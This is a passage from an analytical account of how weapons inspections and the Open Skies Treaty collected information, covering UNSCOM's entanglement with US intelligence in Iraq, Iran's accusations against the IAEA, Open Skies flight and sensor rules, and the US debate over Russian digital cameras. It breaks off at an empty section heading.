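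Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq was trapped by its own lies, because both new admissions and continued denial made the Security Council unlikely to lift the sanctions. This began in the spring of 1991, when Iraqi scientists advised full disclosure but Hussein Kamel overruled them and told them to declare only what outsiders already knew. After inspectors caught Iraq moving its uranium-enrichment equipment, the regime still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones. It destroyed them without UN witnesses, so it could never prove how many there had been.

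A meeting in May 1995 illustrates the dilemma. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit the biological programme so that Russia and France could argue for easing the sanctions. Kamel feared that a confession would reopen every other file, since Iraq had hidden the biological weapons in its accounts of the chemical ones. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July that it had made biological agents in bulk but implausibly denied ever putting them into weapons.

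Pauly puts more of the blame on Washington. Punishment can force a government to comply only if the government expects compliance to end the punishment, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. On tapes Pauly cites, Saddam and his advisers complain year after year that no concession brought relief. Saddam eventually told them that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, later agreed that lifting the sanctions had been politically impossible for American leaders. In a first-person account in The Foreign Service Journal (2010), somebody whom senior Iraqis asked to carry messages to the White House writes that Saddam had learned early on that blocking a team for an hour or two would bring only more sanctions and, at worst, limited air strikes.

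The period after Kamel's defection in August 1995 offers the best evidence for telling these explanations apart. Iraqi leaders ordered their people to "release information to the UN without restrictions". They packed documents, microfiches and computer disks into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. Iraq was now giving up many of the papers it had been most afraid to show, yet it still resisted when UNSCOM began investigating the concealment system and asked to enter more military buildings and palaces. Embarrassment about old programmes does not explain why guards would bar a palace with no weapons in it. Braut-Hegghammer grants that Iraq's protectiveness towards its security services and Saddam's residences is not puzzling.

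Despair about the sanctions better explains when Iraq gave up on the inspections altogether. The CIA's review named it as one factor in the August 1998 decision. The two motives reinforced each other, because Iraqi leaders took the inspectors' new interest in palaces as proof that disarmament was a pretext for removing them from power.

Koblentz's evidence has limits. UNSCOM went to the security services because it thought they were hiding weapons, so refusals were bound to be concentrated there. The regime also had crimes to conceal. Braut-Hegghammer says that Iraq had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and that senior officials talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials. The regime therefore had a reason to keep the security services out of its declarations even without foreign spying. When officials considered publishing Iraq's old declarations in newspapers in early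 2002, they objected that this would break non-proliferation obligations, expose former suppliers and reveal operational details of Iraq's missiles. Only the missile objection concerned military security. Fear of spying probably explains much of the dispute over access to buildings between 1996 and 1998, but much less of Iraq's false accounting.

American analysts often recognized that Iraq was deceiving the inspectors but misunderstood why. The National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) quotes the CIA's admission that its analysts had concentrated on the hunt for weapons and thought less about "what would be most important for a paranoid dictatorship to protect". Koblentz argues that this misunderstanding helped set the stage for the 2003 invasion.

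### Access ended before the newspapers reported the interception

The order of events matters because people often say the spying revelations destroyed the inspections. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* gives most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August 1998 | Iraq stops inspections by UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) but lets monitoring of known sites continue |
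| 12 October 1998 | The Washington Post reports on UNSCOM's "Shake the Tree" inspections |
| 31 October 1998 | Iraq stops the monitoring too; President Clinton signs a law making Saddam's removal US policy |
| 14 November 1998 | Under threat of attack, Iraq agrees to cooperate again, but the agreement soon breaks down |
| 16 December 1998 | The inspectors leave Iraq and American and British air strikes begin |
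| 6 January 1999 | The Washington Post and The Boston Globe report that US intelligence used UNSCOM |
| 8 January 1999 | The Post reports American officials' confirmation of the radio interception |
| 4 February 1999 | Richard Butler announces that he will not seek another term as UNSCOM's chairman |
| 2 March 1999 | The Post reports the hidden antennas |

The stories of 6 January came from people in Kofi Annan's office at the UN, who said that the United States had used UNSCOM's work against concealment to learn about Saddam's security services, and had then used that information to choose targets in December. Annan's spokesman said publicly the same day that the UN had only rumours and no evidence. UNSCOM's defenders took the leak as an attempt to push Butler out. Annan had personally negotiated a deal with Saddam in February 1998 to open the presidential sites, and his aides thought that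 Butler's confrontational style had helped to wreck it. They may also have leaked the story simply because the UN could hardly let one member use its inspectors to overthrow another's government.

American officials had an interest in confirming the radio interception. UNSCOM had requested it, so the officials could present the affair as the assistance that UN resolutions called for.

When Scott Ritter resigned in August 1998, he complained that Washington was too timid in supporting the inspections. By February 1999 he was accusing it of exploiting them, and alleged that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992. The two complaints are compatible, but they made it easy for his critics to call him inconsistent. The motives of the Post's unnamed sources on the hidden antennas remain unknown.

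### Whether the inspections helped to choose bombing targets

Operation Desert Fox, the air campaign of December 1998, lasted about 70 hours. Its official purpose was to weaken Iraq's ability to make banned weapons and threaten its neighbours. Arkin obtained the list of 100 targets and reported in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999) that only 13 were connected with chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles. Another 35 were air defences, which attackers usually hit first to protect their aircraft, and three were Republican Guard bases in the south. The remaining 49 belonged to the regime and included palaces, the secret police and the units that guarded and transported Saddam.

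The target list was detailed enough to include the barracks of individual Special Republican Guard battalions at the Radwaniyah complex outside Baghdad. The strikes also hit the Special Security Organization's computer centre and the office of Saddam's chief of staff. Installations connected with Saddam's protection made up a fifth of all targets in 1998, whereas the coalition had struck only two in the 1991 war.

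UNSCOM kept a folder on each building it meant to inspect. Arkin, a defence analyst who had communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts familiar with the planning, wrote that these folders became the basis for the ones that pilots and missile crews used. UNSCOM was also watching all the suspected missile plants by camera and had catalogued irreplaceable machines there. A planner could use such a catalogue to work out which building to destroy.

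The target list shows that Washington knew a great deal about Saddam's guards, but not how it found out. Arkin's sources were mostly unnamed. The United States had satellites, defectors and seven years of U-2 film, and UNSCOM's folders already contained American imagery, so even an insider would struggle to tell what the inspectors had added. The intercepted radio traffic touched on possible targets and may also have contributed. Ritter's claim about the barracks in Tikrit adds little, because it is only his inference.

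Even so, the planners probably used some of UNSCOM's work. The folders are the most plausible source, and using them would not have required a covert operation. Inspectors and people planning a bombing both need to know which building belongs to which unit and how to get in. The Americans on UNSCOM's staff and the governments that briefed its teams had seen much of this material in their normal work.

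General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, had insisted on striking only sites that his staff could identify with high certainty. According to Arkin, they could find no chemical or biological weapons sites that met this standard. After seven years of inspections, the United States could locate Saddam's bodyguards far more precisely than the weapons it was accusing him of hiding. Most of those weapons no longer existed, but nobody in Washington knew that.

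Pauly mentions the argument that asking Iraq to list its former weapons facilities was like asking it for a list of targets. For Baghdad, the bombing of December 1998 confirmed this suspicion, and an Iraqi official who already held it in 1997 would have felt vindicated by the choice of targets.

### What ended UNSCOM

Ritter said that the December air strikes were how "the U.S. killed UNSCOM", as Weiner (1999) reported in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*. Arms Control Today said that the newspaper reports might have "fatally undermined" the commission's credibility. The dates fit Ritter's claim better. When the first reports appeared on 6 January, UNSCOM had not run a normal inspection programme for five months and had had no inspectors in Iraq for three weeks. After the strikes, Iraq refused even to discuss their return until the Security Council lifted the sanctions.

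The commission had also lost the Council's united support. France and Russia had favoured easing the sanctions step by step since 1994, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Secrecy made the split worse, because knowing less about UNSCOM's methods gave France, Russia and China less reason to defend it. Gordon Oehler, who had run the CIA's centre for tracking the spread of weapons, told Weiner that sharing secret information with those three governments would "kill" the work. He may have been right about the need for secrecy, since their inspectors were suspected of leaking to Baghdad.

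So the newspaper reports cannot have ended the inspections. Iraq's knowledge of the spying may still have helped end them, because Iraq had found out about the Israeli connection months before it shut the inspectors out. The evidence is circumstantial, and in the 1998 discussions that Pauly quotes, Saddam complains mainly that compliance never gained him anything.

The reports of spying made it much harder to revive UNSCOM. By mid-January 1999 Russia wanted to abolish it, and France and Russia were proposing to lift the oil embargo in exchange for a new monitoring system. Governments that had grown tired of the sanctions could now object to the inspectors on principle. Council members were already criticizing Butler before the reports appeared, and the reports left him with even fewer defenders. He stepped down when his term ended in June.

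On 30 January 1999 the Council set up a panel under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, to suggest how inspections might resume. Of its 20 members, 11 came from UNSCOM and three from the IAEA, so it was unlikely to condemn the inspectors. According to Springer's summary, the panel's report of 27 March found that Iraq had lost most of its banned weapons programmes but that important gaps remained, especially over biological weapons. The panel wanted a monitoring system that would be, "if anything, more intrusive than the one so far practiced".

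To deal with the spying, the panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, and that it use monitoring only to carry out the Council's resolutions. The panel accepted that inspectors would still see sensitive things and tried to change whom they worked for. Its advice would have had more effect on the seconded inspectors than on the hidden antennas, because putting inspectors on a UN salary would not have exposed the antennas.

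### How UNMOVIC's rules worked in 2002 and 2003

The Security Council took most of 1999 to agree on a successor to UNSCOM. On 17 December it passed Resolution 1284, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining, and created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's staff were to be international civil servants, drawn from as many countries as possible. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids such staff to take instructions from any government. UNSCOM's inspectors had worked under a similar prohibition while on mission, but in practice UNMOVIC's were more independent because it paid them itself, out of Iraqi oil revenue, and they no longer had employers at home.

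Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA until 1997, became UNMOVIC's chairman. He still wanted governments to tell him where to look, but he insisted that UNMOVIC give them no intelligence in exchange. Under this rule, debriefings like those at the Gateway office in Bahrain were no longer acceptable.

Despite these changes, Saddam rejected Resolution 1284, which offered to suspend the sanctions for renewable periods of 120 days if Iraq cooperated, and kept inspectors out for almost three more years. He gave way only in the autumn of 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. The first teams began work on 27 November.

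Iraq then allowed much better access than before. Braut-Hegghammer found orders telling Iraqi officials to admit inspectors even when they arrived without their Iraqi escorts. A team entered a presidential palace at short notice on 3 December. Blix, quoted by Pauly, remembered an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and produce people for interview. By the time UNMOVIC withdrew on 18 March 2003, it had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) points out that the new teams could work faster because UNSCOM had left them detailed records of many sites.

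The staffing rules may not have caused this success. Iraq admitted the inspectors while an American army was gathering in Kuwait, and it might have admitted UNSCOM under the same pressure. Saddam accepted inspectors in his palaces once the alternative was an invasion, although he had at least as much reason as before to worry about what they would see. This suggests that a serious enough threat could outweigh his fear of spying.

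The rules did not persuade Iraqi leaders that the new inspectors were independent. In a televised speech on 6 January 2003, Saddam accused them of doing intelligence work and compiling lists of scientists. In February the head of Iraq's military industries, Abdul Tawab, told a security meeting that the inspectors were creating a pretext for war and wanted to use Iraqi scientists as tools. Blix could control what his staff told governments in private, but he had to report their findings to the Security Council, which included the United States.

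The one-way rule may have discouraged intelligence agencies from sharing, because they are more generous when they get something back. Some governments did pass on tips, but Blix said in June 2003 that inspectors had found anything at only three of the sites suggested to them, and no weapons of mass destruction at any. The poor results probably had more to do with the quality of the intelligence than with the rule, since there were no weapons to find.

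### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has made a similar charge against the IAEA, the agency that inspects its nuclear sites. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, a day after the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States later joined the attack. Iranian officials said that a report by Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had paved the way for the attack, and state media accused the agency of passing information to Israel. In July Iran suspended cooperation and the remaining inspectors left. Grossi replied in a television interview that nobody could seriously believe an IAEA report had caused the war, and that the report had contained little new.

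The dispute grew after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. That June, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described its lack of access to Iran's nuclear sites as a "proliferation concern", and Iran's deputy foreign minister called the agency's report a tool of political pressure (Space War, *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*). Later that month, Tehran refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites (Deccan Chronicle, *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites*, 2026). The next day, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi insisted that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026).

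In August, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the IAEA could not inspect the damaged sites until there was an approved procedure for doing so in wartime, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. In November he told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had in effect become an enemy who was relaying information to Iran's other enemies. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that the agency did not immediately respond.

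Much less evidence supports Iran's accusation than the one against UNSCOM. American officials confirmed the radio interception in Iraq, but Iran's accusation is supported only by its own officials' statements, and Eslami offered no proof in the remarks that Prensa Latina reported. The timing of the attacks proves little, because Israel has long run its own spies in Iran and both attackers have satellites.

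But the agency could help an attacker even if nobody spied for one. Its job is to tell member governments what it finds, and the United States has a permanent place on the board that receives its reports. Even its confidential reports circulate widely, and AFP journalists saw the one from June 2026. After an air strike, the information needed to check compliance is almost the same as the information needed to choose targets. Inspectors need to establish whether Iran's enriched uranium survived and where it is now, and any government deciding whether to bomb again would want to know the same. Iran therefore has grounds for demanding special rules even if Grossi has never passed a secret to anyone.

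## How the Open Skies Treaty limited what a flight could collect

The diplomats who negotiated the Open Skies Treaty accepted that visitors would bring home some collateral information. They tried to limit it by agreeing on the equipment beforehand, and they involved the host country in almost every stage of a flight so that it would know what the visitors had recorded.

### One flight, from request to archive

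Each member had a passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it could make. *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) sets the passive quota at 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. Germany, France and Britain each had to accept 12 flights, and Portugal two. No member's active quota could exceed its passive quota.

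One member could fly over another more often than it was flown over in return. In the first phase, members accepted only three quarters of their quotas, and the United States took eight of the 31 flights available over Russia and Belarus. Those two could have claimed eight over the United States, but they asked for four and used the rest over Canada and Europe, according to the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. No member could use more than half of its own flights on one country, or take more than half of that country's quota. NATO's members also agreed not to fly over one another, so most of the alliance's flights were over Russia and Ukraine.

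Suppose an American team wanted to photograph bases in western Russia, starting from Kubinka, an airfield near Moscow. It had to notify Russia and every other treaty member at least 72 hours before it arrived. It gave its members' names and passport numbers, identified the aircraft and stated roughly how far it planned to fly, but did not yet reveal the route. Russia had already had a chance to object to the people on the team, because each treaty member circulated a list of up to 400 staff and the others had 30 days to reject anyone on it.

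Russia could also insist on supplying the aircraft itself, which negotiators called the "taxi option". Russia then had no need to worry about equipment hidden on board, but the visitors had reason to fear poor cameras. After the treaty's early phase, a host that chose this option therefore had to provide every type of permitted sensor, working at or near the best performance the treaty allowed.

If the Americans brought their own aircraft, its cameras stayed covered on the way to Kubinka. The crew could remove the covers only from outside the aircraft, so nobody could film during that flight. After landing, Russia could send up to ten inspectors through the aircraft for as long as eight hours. The annexes in Likumi.lv's *Treaty on Open Skies*, a copy on Latvia's legal website, list what the inspectors could bring, including X-ray and ultrasound equipment and a video probe for looking into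 narrow spaces. If they found anything other than the approved sensors and the Americans could not explain it, Russia could forbid the observation flight. The search was meant to find equipment like the antennas that US intelligence reportedly hid in UNSCOM's relay towers.

The Americans handed over their route only after they had reached the airfield, and then normally had to wait at least 24 hours before taking off. They could ask to see any point in Russia. The Russians had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, for instance because of bad weather, but no change could put a place off limits. According to the US analysis, in the Federation of American Scientists copy, this held even where a state had declared the airspace hazardous. A state could set up such zones for safety but not to protect its secrets. This distinction mattered in later disputes over closed airspace. If the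 two sides could not agree within eight hours, the Americans could go home without losing a flight from their quota.

The treaty also limited the route. An aircraft flying from Kubinka could cover at most 5,000 kilometres. It had to fly straight between the points in its flight plan, could not circle over a target and had to stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any country outside the treaty. The visit, from arrival to the end of the flight, could last no more than 96 hours unless both sides agreed to extend it or the host asked for a test flight first.

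This timetable gave the host two chances to hide things. The Congressional Research Service (2016), which advises the US Congress, notes that 72 hours is long enough to suspend a sensitive exercise. The later warning was more useful to the host, who by then knew the route. BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin, describes the 24 hours before take-off as enough time to alert high-security sites and cover sensitive equipment. A host could move a new missile under a roof but could hardly hide an armoured division or a half-built runway. The notice therefore let the host hide small items while visitors could check for the large military preparations that the treaty's negotiators feared most. UNSCOM could not have worked under such a rule, because its inspectors were looking for things that fit on a truck.

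During the flight, Russia could have two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus a monitor at each sensor operator's station. They could walk about the aircraft, enter the cockpit, listen to the radio and write down when each sensor was running. Hungary wanted to use small aircraft with few seats, so on short flights in light aircraft the host could have only two monitors and the interpreter.

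The crew could not transmit pictures from the air. After the flight, the film was sealed in containers while both sides watched. If the Americans chose to develop it themselves, they had to do so within ten days of leaving Russia, and two Russian officials could watch every step. Bad chemicals or the wrong temperature could ruin a negative, so the officials could bring thermometers and litmus paper. The Americans kept the original negative, and the Russians received a complete copy made directly from it. If the aircraft had exposed two originals, the side that had not supplied the aircraft chose one first.

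Every other member could then buy the pictures too. Within seven days of leaving Russia, the Americans had to send all members a report stating where and when each sensor had operated. Any member could use this report to order copies of the parts it wanted, as long as it told Russia what it was ordering. Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim, met bijlagen* (2002), the Dutch official record of the treaty, contains an early decision that the price should be "fair and reasonable" and that the buying and supplying states would agree on it.

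The right to copies helped countries that had no satellites and could not afford a suitable aircraft. It also made a flight's findings harder to misrepresent, because the host and its neighbours could look at the same negative. But a secret that one visitor happened to photograph became available to more than 30 governments.

### The permitted sensors

The treaty allowed an aircraft to carry four kinds of sensor and limited how much detail each could record. The figures below are ground resolutions, meaning the smallest distance between two objects at which an observer can tell them apart. A smaller figure means a sharper picture.

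| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 cm | One panoramic camera, one pointing down and one to each side; coverage up to 50 km on either side of the route |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | None on the number of cameras |
| Infrared line scanner, which records heat | 50 cm | One device; no use before 2006 unless both states agreed |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m | One unit, viewing a strip up to 25 km wide on one side at a time |

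American and Russian engineers measured radar resolution differently, so the treaty states the radar limit by both methods. The limit is three metres by the American method and five metres by the Russian one, which tests whether two metal reflectors appear as separate points. Without both figures, each side could have accused the other of exceeding the limit while both were obeying it.

In *Open Skies in Turbulence* (2023), Hartwig Spitzer, a physicist at the University of Hamburg, writes that the permitted sensors could reliably identify tanks and combat aircraft but did not allow detailed analysis of them. Long-range bombers, missile silos and ships able to carry nuclear weapons were easy to recognise. Individual warheads were not visible, and troops could put the smaller launchers for short-range nuclear weapons under cover.

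The American analysis gives two reasons for the performance limits. The negotiators wanted to keep out systems good enough to gather "overly intrusive data", and they needed a standard for hosts to meet when they supplied the aircraft. The 30-centimetre limit therefore prevented visitors from bringing a much better camera and hosts from offering a much worse one.

### Why the treaty banned eavesdropping and secret cameras

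Article IV of the treaty bans collecting, processing, recording or relaying electronic signals on board, and the equipment for doing so. It makes exceptions for what the aircraft and its approved sensors need to work, because radar and a pilot's radio both receive radio waves. According to the US analysis, the main aim was to prevent the flights from collecting signals intelligence.

The treaty does not explain the ban, but the likely reasons are that a radio receiver could collect too much and would be hard to limit. A photograph with a resolution of 30 centimetres shows that an air-defence radar exists and roughly what kind it is. A receiver flown past the same radar could record its frequencies and pulses, which an attacker would need in order to jam it. It could also pick up conversations unrelated to troop numbers. The negotiators could limit a camera with a single figure for resolution,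 but no comparable figure separates harmless from dangerous radio traffic. UNSCOM's radio recordings in Iraq later raised the same difficulty.

Sensors also had to be commercially available to all members. The official analysis again gives no reason, but it does explain that the negotiators chose infrared line scanners over more sophisticated heat sensors to avoid problems with technology transfer, meaning the spread of sensitive know-how to other countries. The same concern may explain the commercial rule. Foreign experts had the right to examine every sensor closely, so a state that fitted a secret military camera would have revealed it to its rivals. Commercial equipment avoided this problem and let examiners compare a camera with its maker's published specifications. A poorer or less advanced member could also, at least in principle, buy what the richer ones used.

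### How a resolution limit becomes a minimum height

No camera has a fixed ground resolution, because everything on the ground looks smaller from higher up. The members therefore had to turn the 30-centimetre limit into a height below which an aircraft could not use a particular camera. For a digital camera, a simple formula gives the approximate width of ground that one pixel covers:

pixel size on the ground = height × pixel width ÷ focal length

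A lens with a longer focal length magnifies more. If a camera has pixels 10 micrometres (0.01 millimetres) wide and a 100-millimetre lens, each pixel is one ten-thousandth as wide as the focal length. From 3,000 metres, it therefore covers one ten-thousandth of that height, or 30 centimetres of ground. At 1,500 metres, each pixel would cover only 15 centimetres, which would break the limit. A 200-millimetre lens would have the same effect at 3,000 metres, and the aircraft would have to climb to 6,000 metres to comply. A more powerful lens therefore gave a state no extra detail, and flying higher put more cloud between the camera and the ground.

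The treaty's test measured what a person could see in the picture, which depends on more than pixels. The aircraft flew over a target of black and white bars, painted in groups of different widths. Examiners looked at the original negative and found the narrowest bars they could tell apart. The resolution was the width of one of those bars. This measurement reflected the effects of the lens, the filter, the film and any blurring from the aircraft's movement.

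Contrast also affects the result, because black bars on white are easier to see than a green truck on grass. The members therefore agreed on a standard contrast and corrected for the difference. In the decision they adopted in June 1992, the calculation for each pass over the target is:

minimum height = height flown × (30 ÷ L) × (0.4 ÷ K)^0.45

L is the width in centimetres of the narrowest visible bar, and K is the contrast of the target as it appears on the film, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreed standard is 0.4, at which the light bars are about 2.3 times as bright as the dark ones. Suppose that an aircraft flies over at 2,000 metres and the examiners can make out bars 25 centimetres wide. At standard contrast, the minimum height would be 2,000 × 30 ÷ 25, or 2,400 metres. If the target's contrast is 0.6, the bars are easier to see than they would be at standard contrast. The last term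 is about 0.83, and the minimum drops to 2,000 metres. The examiners repeated the measurement on at least five passes and took the average.

A camera whose pixels cover exactly 30 centimetres will usually have a measured resolution coarser than 30 centimetres on this test. A bar as wide as a pixel will often straddle two pixels, and both will come out grey, so the examiners would need wider bars to see a pattern. The pixel formula is therefore stricter than the test, and under the test the camera in the first example might be able to fly somewhat below 3,000 metres.

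The result was a height above the ground, but pilots measure altitude by air pressure, which indicates their height above sea level. The Open Skies Consultative Commission, where the members met in Vienna to run the treaty, set out a method for calculating the permitted flight altitude in *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994). Over a plateau 2,000 metres high, a camera with a minimum height of 3,000 metres has to fly at least 5,000 metres above sea level. If bad weather forced the aircraft below the minimum, the host could order the crew to stop using the camera.

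### How members approved new equipment

Before a type of aircraft could make its first observation flight, its owner had to invite the other members to examine it, a process called certification. The owner gave 60 days' notice and, at least two weeks beforehand, sent photographs and operating instructions for each sensor. Up to 40 experts could attend, at most four from any country. They had up to three working days to examine the aircraft on the ground, and the owner had to open panels and compartments to show them how each sensor's parts connected. The aircraft then flew over the test bars, and everyone analysed the results together.

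The members that took part in a certification had to agree on the report before the aircraft could be used, and those that stayed away could not challenge the findings afterwards. The need for agreement protected members from cameras they did not trust, but it also let one country delay another's equipment. In 2006 the commission's sensor group began work on new procedures to reduce such conflicts, according to the group's account, held by the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosted the commission's meetings. The procedures, which the commission later adopted, covered sharing and reviewing sensor data before a certification and settling disagreements during one.

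The commission could act only if no member objected, so a dispute unrelated to cameras could stall it. Turkey does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus and had blocked its application to join the treaty since 2002. From January 2011 Turkey refused to approve any agenda that mentioned the application, while Greece and others insisted on keeping it. According to Spitzer, the commission could not hold a regular decision-making session until October. It then distributed the next year's flights, but the dispute still threatened the decisions that Russia needed before it could certify the sensors on a new aircraft.

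### From film to digital cameras

The treaty specified black-and-white film for still cameras, and some of the first cameras used 1970s technology. By 2007 commercial aerial photography had largely gone digital and suitable film was becoming obsolete. Amending the treaty would have required every member to ratify the change, but the negotiators had foreseen this problem and let the commission update the list of sensors by consensus instead.

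The commission's experts began studying digital cameras in 2006. Spitzer writes that it took four years of talks and practical tests to overcome members' reservations, mainly Russia's. In 2010 the commission agreed that members could use commercial digital cameras under the rules for video cameras, which had the same 30-centimetre limit. Russia then became the first member to order them, buying three from a German manufacturer. Further decisions in 2015 set out how the treaty's procedures would apply as members replaced film with digital equipment.

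In February 2016 Russia submitted technical data on a digital camera for its Tu-154 observation aircraft. A US State Department spokesperson, quoted in SC Magazine, said that this started a 120-day certification period and that the treaty permitted digital sensors once the members had certified them. The certification took place that June. According to Ruaviation, Russia's defence ministry said that experts from 22 member states had confirmed that the system complied with the treaty, after about 300 tests in the air and on the ground over three years. Aviation Week reports that Russia made the first digital flights under the treaty.

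The United States was behind in replacing film cameras. In early 2016 it hired a contractor, KIHOMAC, for $36.6 million to replace those on its OC-135B aircraft, according to Teledyne Imaging, a camera manufacturer. Teledyne adds that some in the US Air Force worried that computer processing could bring out detail finer than 30 centimetres. It names no official, so this is weak evidence of how many people shared the concern. The concern is reasonable, though, because the 1992 test relied on inspecting the original negative by eye. It did not measure what an analyst might later extract, for example by combining several overlapping pictures of the same building.

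Digital cameras could also record more information at the same resolution. Spitzer notes that the models the commission approved in 2010 could have four colour channels, including near-infrared light, which the eye cannot see. Living plants reflect this light strongly and many paints and fabrics do not, so a colour picture may reveal a camouflaged vehicle that a black-and-white one of equal resolution misses. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, says some critics of the Russian request feared it would give Moscow more precise intelligence. Certification could answer only part of that objection, because it could show that the camera's resolution was no finer than the 30-centimetre limit but not that pictures at that resolution were harmless.

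### What the rules left open

The treaty let visiting states observe any point in the host's territory, whether a power station or a tank regiment, without explaining why. Spitzer estimated that a single flight in good weather could cover between 30 and 50 military sites, along with whatever lay between them. When planning its flights for the year, a state could choose routes to check on troop movements or to fill gaps in its maps, and the mission plan would look much the same either way.

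The rules also did not limit what a state could build up over time. Members made 739 flights between August 2002 and the end of 2010. They could keep the pictures indefinitely, and the treaty let them test the film processing to make sure that negatives would survive in a permanent archive. A single photograph of an airbase shows only what was there on one morning, but a series covering ten years may show how often the aircraft leave, which hangars the base no longer uses and where the new fuel tanks went. Members could also buy pictures from other members' flights, as the United States did for flights over Russia and Belarus.

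The treaty required members to use the data "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty", but gave them no way to check whether others complied. The treaty's purposes included openness about military activities, monitoring of arms control agreements and crisis management, which are broad enough to cover most of what a military analyst does. People in Washington later disagreed about whether Russia used its pictures to prepare for attacks on the United States and Europe. A host received copies of the pictures, so it knew what its visitors had taken home. It could also X-ray their aircraft, but it had no right to inspect the offices where their analysts worked.

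## Did Open Skies photographs give Russia useful intelligence?

The American complaint about Russian flights began with the change from film to digital cameras. In September 2013 Russia presented an An-30B aircraft with digital sensors for inspection. According to a May 2020 paper from Russia's Foreign Ministry, experts from dozens of states attended and only the Americans refused to approve the aircraft. They approved it eight months later. During the delay, Mike Rogers of Michigan, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to President Obama urging him to reject the upgrade (House Intelligence Committee, *HPSCI Chairman Mike Rogers Urges President Obama to Reject President Putin’s Attempt*, 2014).

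Over the next six years, officers and politicians in Washington built a larger case. They argued that digital pictures were easier than film to process and combine, and that Russian crews could photograph ports and power stations as well as military bases. Each picture was lawful, but they said a collection built up over several years could help somebody plan an attack. They also said Russia's own satellites could not supply the same pictures. Most of the case depends on this last claim, because if Russia could already see these places from orbit, the flights gave it little new information.

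### What American officials said, and what they kept secret

Both sides of the argument can quote Admiral Cecil Haney, who led US Strategic Command, which was in charge of American nuclear forces. In 2015 he told Congress that the flights had "not significantly impacted" his command's capabilities, any more than they had since 2002. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia’s Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA “Concern”* contrasts this with the much more pessimistic view of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service.

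By early 2016 Haney himself sounded more worried. He wrote to another congressman called Mike Rogers, from Alabama, that the treaty had become "a critical component of Russia's intelligence collection capability directed at the United States". In further excerpts published by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, he warned that Russian flights could collect information on critical infrastructure as well as military installations, and that the costs of guarding against this were increasingly hard to estimate.

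Both statements can be true. In 2015 Haney was saying that his forces could still do their job, whereas the letter was about what Russia could learn, including about places he did not command. Circumstances had also changed by the time of the letter. Russia, which had used digital cameras only on its shorter-range aircraft over Europe, was about to bring them to the United States.

Haney was milder in public. At a hearing on 24 February 2016, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Strategic Forces Posture* (2017), he said he was concerned about any nation learning more about American infrastructure, but he also expressed respect for the treaty and the openness it allowed. When Rogers asked what the Russians were flying over, Haney suggested discussing it in a closed session. Russia already knew the routes, but it might have learned from American comments on them which of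 its pictures were valuable.

Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, the DIA's director, gave the fullest public version of the case. In February 2015 he told Congress only that he was very concerned and would explain in a closed hearing. On 2 March 2016, according to the U.S. House transcript, he compared the change to digital cameras with going from Polaroids to high-definition pictures, and said it would give Russia "incredible foundational intelligence on critical infrastructure, bases, ports, all of our facilities". Foundational intelligence is basic reference knowledge, such as the location and layout of sites. Stewart presented this as his opinion and gave no examples, as would be expected in an open hearing.

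Other critics added little evidence. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that Pentagon officials believed Russia was "going beyond the original intent of the treaty", according to the Free Beacon, which quotes only that phrase. In 2016 three Republican committee chairmen, Ed Royce, Devin Nunes and Mac Thornberry, asked Obama to reject the new cameras. Their letter, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Royce, Nunes, Thornberry Call on President Obama to Deny Russia Use of Advanced Spy Cameras*, accuses Russia of using the flights to expand its espionage. It relies on Haney and Stewart for its claims about the intelligence value of the pictures.

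The US government was divided over the treaty. On the day Stewart testified, the State Department issued a statement defending it, and Defense News described a split between diplomats and military and intelligence officials. The Pentagon had also overruled or satisfied at least one internal critic. In 2015, Rogers of Alabama asked whether the head of US European Command had opposed approving the Russian request the year before. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, did not deny it. He replied that officials had taken the commander's advice into account and that other parts of the policy would ease the specific concerns. A classified letter set out the concerns and the remedies, so outsiders could not judge whether the remedies were adequate.

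### What digital cameras changed

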